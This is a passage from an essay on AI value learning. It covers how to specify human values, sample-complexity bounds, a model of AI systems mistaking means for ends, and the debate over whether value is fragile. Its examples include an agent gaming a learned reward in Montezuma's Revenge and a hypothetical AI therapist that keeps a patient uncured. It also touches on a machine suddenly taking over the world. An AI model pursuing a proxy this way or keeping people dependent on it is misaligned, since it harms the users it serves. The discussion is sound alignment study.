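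A good pointer may need to be longer than it first appears, because "what people want" could mean what they want now or what they would want after thinking it over, and could include or leave out wants they are ashamed of. Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025) proposes a pointer that tries to settle some of this. It defines human values as the evolved adaptations that people, as social animals, have about outcomes, and leaves the details to future research. Dearnaley accepts that human values are complex and fragile, that evolutionary psychology is nowhere near able to describe them fully, and that many of its present hypotheses are merely plausible.

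This pointer picks out different values depending on which account of the four goods is true. If a wish for status is innate, the definition includes it. If a man has learned to love money by association, as Mill described, his love of money is not an adaptation, and the definition seems to leave it out even though he wants money for its own sake. Dearnaley allows that an adaptation can depend on upbringing, such as a tendency to give more weight to social cohesion after growing up in a dangerous society. Such adaptations might include a general tendency to value whatever proved useful in childhood, but that would be hard to tell from ordinary learning.

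A machine that looks at people also needs enough examples to learn from. Gunnar Zarncke's *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026) argues that this is possible only if evolution has squeezed human motivation through a few narrow channels. Zarncke uses a formula by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for how many demonstrations are enough to learn to act as well as an expert:

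m ≥ 2k / [ε(1 − γ)]² × ln(2k/δ).

Here k is the number of features the expert cares about, ε is the acceptable error, δ is the chance of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the expert looks. With an error of 0.1, a 5 per cent chance of failure and a horizon of about 100 steps, ten features require about 120 million demonstrations and a thousand require about 21 billion.

The formula guarantees that these numbers are enough, but a good method might need far fewer. Zarncke says he is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers. He also proposes a test. If people's values depend on about ten features, a program that predicts their choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and only slowly after that.

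But a small number of features can still need a long description. One reader pointed out that an AI model may represent elephants with a single direction in its internal space, yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The number is useful only to something that already has the concept of an elephant. The same reader argued that the length of a reward function doesn't usefully limit the length of the description needed for the values a mind learns from it, because the mind learns from so much experience. The reader granted that unlimited computing power would change this, since simple physical laws produced the experience too. That is much like finding human values by re-running evolution, which Yudkowsky had already set aside as impractical.

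### Mistaking a means for an end

Suppose a computer assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it would do better to look for a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this example to introduce a mathematical result about how much harm can come from mistaking a means for an end.

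Their model has three states: an ordinary state, a means and an end. The ordinary state has a reward of 0, the means has a reward of −1 because it is slightly unpleasant, and the end has a large reward, M. The agent can reach the end only through the means, and afterwards it returns to the ordinary state, where it usually waits a long time for another chance. It can also stay in the means as long as it likes. The agent aims to maximize its average reward per step.

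The means has a low reward but a high value, in the sense used in the theory of learning, because it leads to the end. Marklund and colleagues say that a machine conflates the two if it pursues a mixture:

proxy reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value.

The machine has the goal right if β is 0 and treats value as though it were reward if β is 1. We can work through the model with M = 1,000 and an average wait of 98 steps, so a full cycle averages 100 steps.

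| State | True reward | Value, compared with the ordinary state | Proxy reward if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 979 | 48 |
| End | 1,000 | 990 | 999.5 |

An agent that keeps going round the cycle gets a true reward of 999 every 100 steps, or about 10 per step. Its proxy reward is about 10.5 per step. If it instead stops at the means, it gets a proxy reward of 48 per step, so an agent that maximises the proxy will stop there. Its true reward is then −1 per step for ever, the worst average possible in the model. In this example, any β above about 1.1 per cent causes this.

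Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, if the end is rewarding enough and the chances to reach it are rare enough. They also show how a machine might make this mistake. A common method of learning goals from people's choices assumes that people choose whatever is more rewarding at the time, but people also think about what each option will lead to. If people choose this way between single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward. With longer sequences, it learns a blend of reward and value.

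Something similar has happened in the computer game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human judgements climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist washing his hands for a minute, then for longer and longer. A machine that treated resisting for a minute as an end in itself might keep asking for one-minute efforts and never cure him, since a cured patient would stop coming.

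According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable if its best states cannot recur often, and if the agent can often return to some useful state that is much worse than average. Money and power fit the second condition fairly well. People can always earn a little more or gain a little more influence, and the work may be tedious or unpleasant. Suppose Ruth dislikes committee lunches but goes to them because she needs votes for her promotion. An assistant that treated the lunches as something she enjoyed could fill her diary with them for years. A mistake about friendship would usually do less harm, because time with friends tends to be pleasant even when it leads to nothing else.

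The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of conflation is probably too strict to fit real cases exactly. But because of this result, we can't be safe just by listing every plausible want. If status is only a means, the extra 100 bits for status could make the description worse as well as longer.

The opposite mistake is also possible, since some means do become ends. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. By that definition, a machine that learned people's value function would have learned their values, but according to Marklund and colleagues, it might have made the worst possible mistake. The definition works well for Mill's miser but not for Alice's vegetables. If Alice found out that vegetables did nothing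 for her health, she would stop eating them, but a machine that had recorded vegetables as one of her ends would keep serving them. A machine therefore needs to know how new information would change each want, which the removal test is meant to show.

### Whether to keep wanting status

People can change their minds about what they want when they learn where the want came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that use the evolutionary origin of a value to cast doubt on it, and count them among the best arguments from scientific evidence for changing our values. We can apply one to status:

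1. Selection made people want status because those who wanted it left more descendants.
2. It would have done so whether or not status was worth wanting.
3. So the fact that people want status is no evidence that it is worth wanting.

The conclusion seems right, but it does not show that status is worthless or that Ruth should stop wanting it. The same argument applies to parents' love for their children, and few parents would love their children less after hearing it. Ruth would have a reason to doubt that respect is good in itself if her only reason for believing it was how strongly she felt about it. But she may simply like being respected, without relying on any such belief.

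Similarly, discovering how a want was learned is not always a reason to give it up. Suppose Ruth discovers that she came to enjoy praise only because her parents used to follow it with a treat. If she still wants praise for the sake of treats, she should give up that want, because praise no longer brings any. But if she now enjoys praise for itself, the discovery gives her no reason to stop.

Ruth would have a better reason to change if her craving for respect conflicted with something else she wants. Dearnaley gives the example of the taste for sugar and fat, which served our ancestors well but now makes many people ill. He says societies usually let people do as they like when the stakes are low, and use warnings and social pressure when they are higher. Many people welcome the pressure, because they like sugar but also want to live. Ruth might likewise decide to resist her craving if she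 were losing sleep and friends because of it. Those losses would be her reason for resisting it, even though its evolutionary history would help explain why she has it.

A want that only some people can satisfy causes a different problem. Yudkowsky once proposed that a powerful machine should aim at our coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would agree in wanting "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. If everyone wants to be first, no two people want the same outcome. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, points out that many people want status and pleasure for themselves and their families. Such wants might fade when people reflect, or people might get enough of these things and turn to more impartial aims. Carlsmith thinks either would be convenient, but that nobody has shown that it would happen.

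We could keep part of the want for status in a shared ideal. The formula that Anderson and Hildreth used implies that a person's satisfaction with her status rises with

ln(own status) − γ × ln(others' status).

If everybody's status doubles, each person gains (1 − γ) × ln 2. The estimate of γ is shaky, but at about 0.5 it implies that each person gains about half of what she would if only her own status doubled. A society in which people respected one another more could therefore satisfy about half of the want for status. If γ were 1, it could satisfy none of it.

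A description of what people value could also include the other half. "Each person wants to rank above others" is a short sentence, even though it describes billions of conflicting wants. An ideal for everyone also has to deal with the conflict, and Dearnaley thinks evolution has given people some of the means to do so. He says that he wants all the money in every bank vault in town, but that people have also evolved a sense of fairness and a readiness to punish thieves. But one reader commented on his proposal that copying wants for dominance and hierarchy into an AI could be even more dangerous than copying the human wish to survive, and concluded that human values should not be the standard for what is good or safe.

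### Can we separate means from ends?

All of this assumes that means and ends are different. John Dewey doubted that anyone could judge an end apart from what it takes to reach it. In 1939 he retold Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork, in which a house burns down with pigs inside and the owners like the taste of the meat. From then on, whenever people want pork, they build a house, shut pigs in it and burn it down. Dewey thought the story absurd because whether an end is worth pursuing depends on the means it requires, and because people revise their ends as they learn what the means involve. Once reached, an end also becomes a condition for whatever the person does next.

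Much of this is compatible with the distinction. The people in the story care about houses as well as pork, so U should include both, and burning a house for a meal then gets a low score. The loss of the house matters even if pork is an end. Dewey may also be right that people often find out what they want by trying to get it. Ruth might discover as head of department that she enjoys teaching junior staff and cares little for the title. This would change what she treats as an end, but it would not show that she has no ends.

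The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a different objection, based on an analogy with genes. Plants hardly ever lose the genes for making chlorophyll, because those genes came early and so much now depends on them that they are very hard to replace. Later genes mostly help to pass them on, but that does not make the chlorophyll genes "terminal" and the later ones "instrumental", since natural selection does not favor chlorophyll for its own sake. Ngo thinks human values develop in the same way. People start with a few early values and adopt strategies for satisfying them, and some of those strategies become fixed and lead to further strategies. He would describe a person by which goals have power over which others and how easily she could replace each one, without dividing them into means and ends.

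The best reply is that an instrumental want depends on beliefs, as Alice's want for vegetables does, and a terminal want does not. Ngo's account also has trouble explaining why people come to love some activities and not others. Many people work for decades at jobs they never come to enjoy, although the work has been a strategy for satisfying nearly all their other wants. If every strategy tended to become a value, we would expect more of them to enjoy their jobs. Other people love skiing or singing the first time they try it, before it has served any purpose.

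Ngo can answer that belief-dependence comes in degrees. Ruth might want the headship a little less after the inheritance, and a little less again if the appointment were secret, but never lose interest entirely. This is probably true of many ambitions. It is a reason to record how strongly each want depends on the others, but not a reason to abandon the distinction. Ten goals have 90 possible one-way connections, and if each takes 5 bits to describe, the full description grows from 1,000 bits to 1,450. Ngo's picture may therefore make the number of ends uncertain, but it doesn't suggest that human values are simple.

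### How much a small error matters

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it reliably inherited human morals in detail. Ten years later Katja Grace, who also studies risks from AI, said she was not convinced. The usual examples of this fragility involve someone listing what is valuable and forgetting a whole item, such as consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting that it has nostrils. A program that has learned from many pictures of faces makes different mistakes, and most of its faces look right. A machine that learned human values from examples might likewise get them slightly wrong without leaving out anything essential.

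Critics replied that a powerful machine would look for the most extreme example of what it had learned to value, not a typical one, so an ordinary picture of a face is the wrong comparison. The picture that a program rates as most face-like may not look like a face at all. The three-state model partly supports the critics. At β = 0.05 the machine's version of the goal is 95 per cent right, but it still ends up with the worst possible result because it pursues that version as far as it can.

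Grace's other doubt was about how quickly AI would gain influence. She granted that small errors would matter a great deal if one machine suddenly took over the world and kept its values forever. But if AI gains influence gradually, people may be able to correct the errors as they appear. Whether value is fragile in practice then depends partly on whether people can correct the errors fast enough.

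In 2021 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that people in this discussion were talking past each other. In his view, fragility measures how sensitive an outcome is to a change, so we have to say what changes and what happens afterwards. A one-word error in a description of status may have dreadful results if a machine pursues that description without limit, but barely noticeable ones if a hospital uses it to write a promotions policy. John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that it would be more useful to ask which kinds of small change cause large losses, because the answer could apply to many situations. Both proposals seem better than asking only whether value is fragile.

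Carlsmith applied the idea to people. If any small difference in values leads to a worthless future under extreme pressure, the differences between two people might be enough. Suppose Ruth wants respect for its own sake and her brother sees it only as a way to get things done. A future built entirely to his taste might contain no admiration, and by the strictest version of the argument, Ruth should regard that future as hardly better than a universe full of paperclips. This is hard to believe, and Carlsmith himself thinks a great many people would do far better than paperclips if they had that kind of power.
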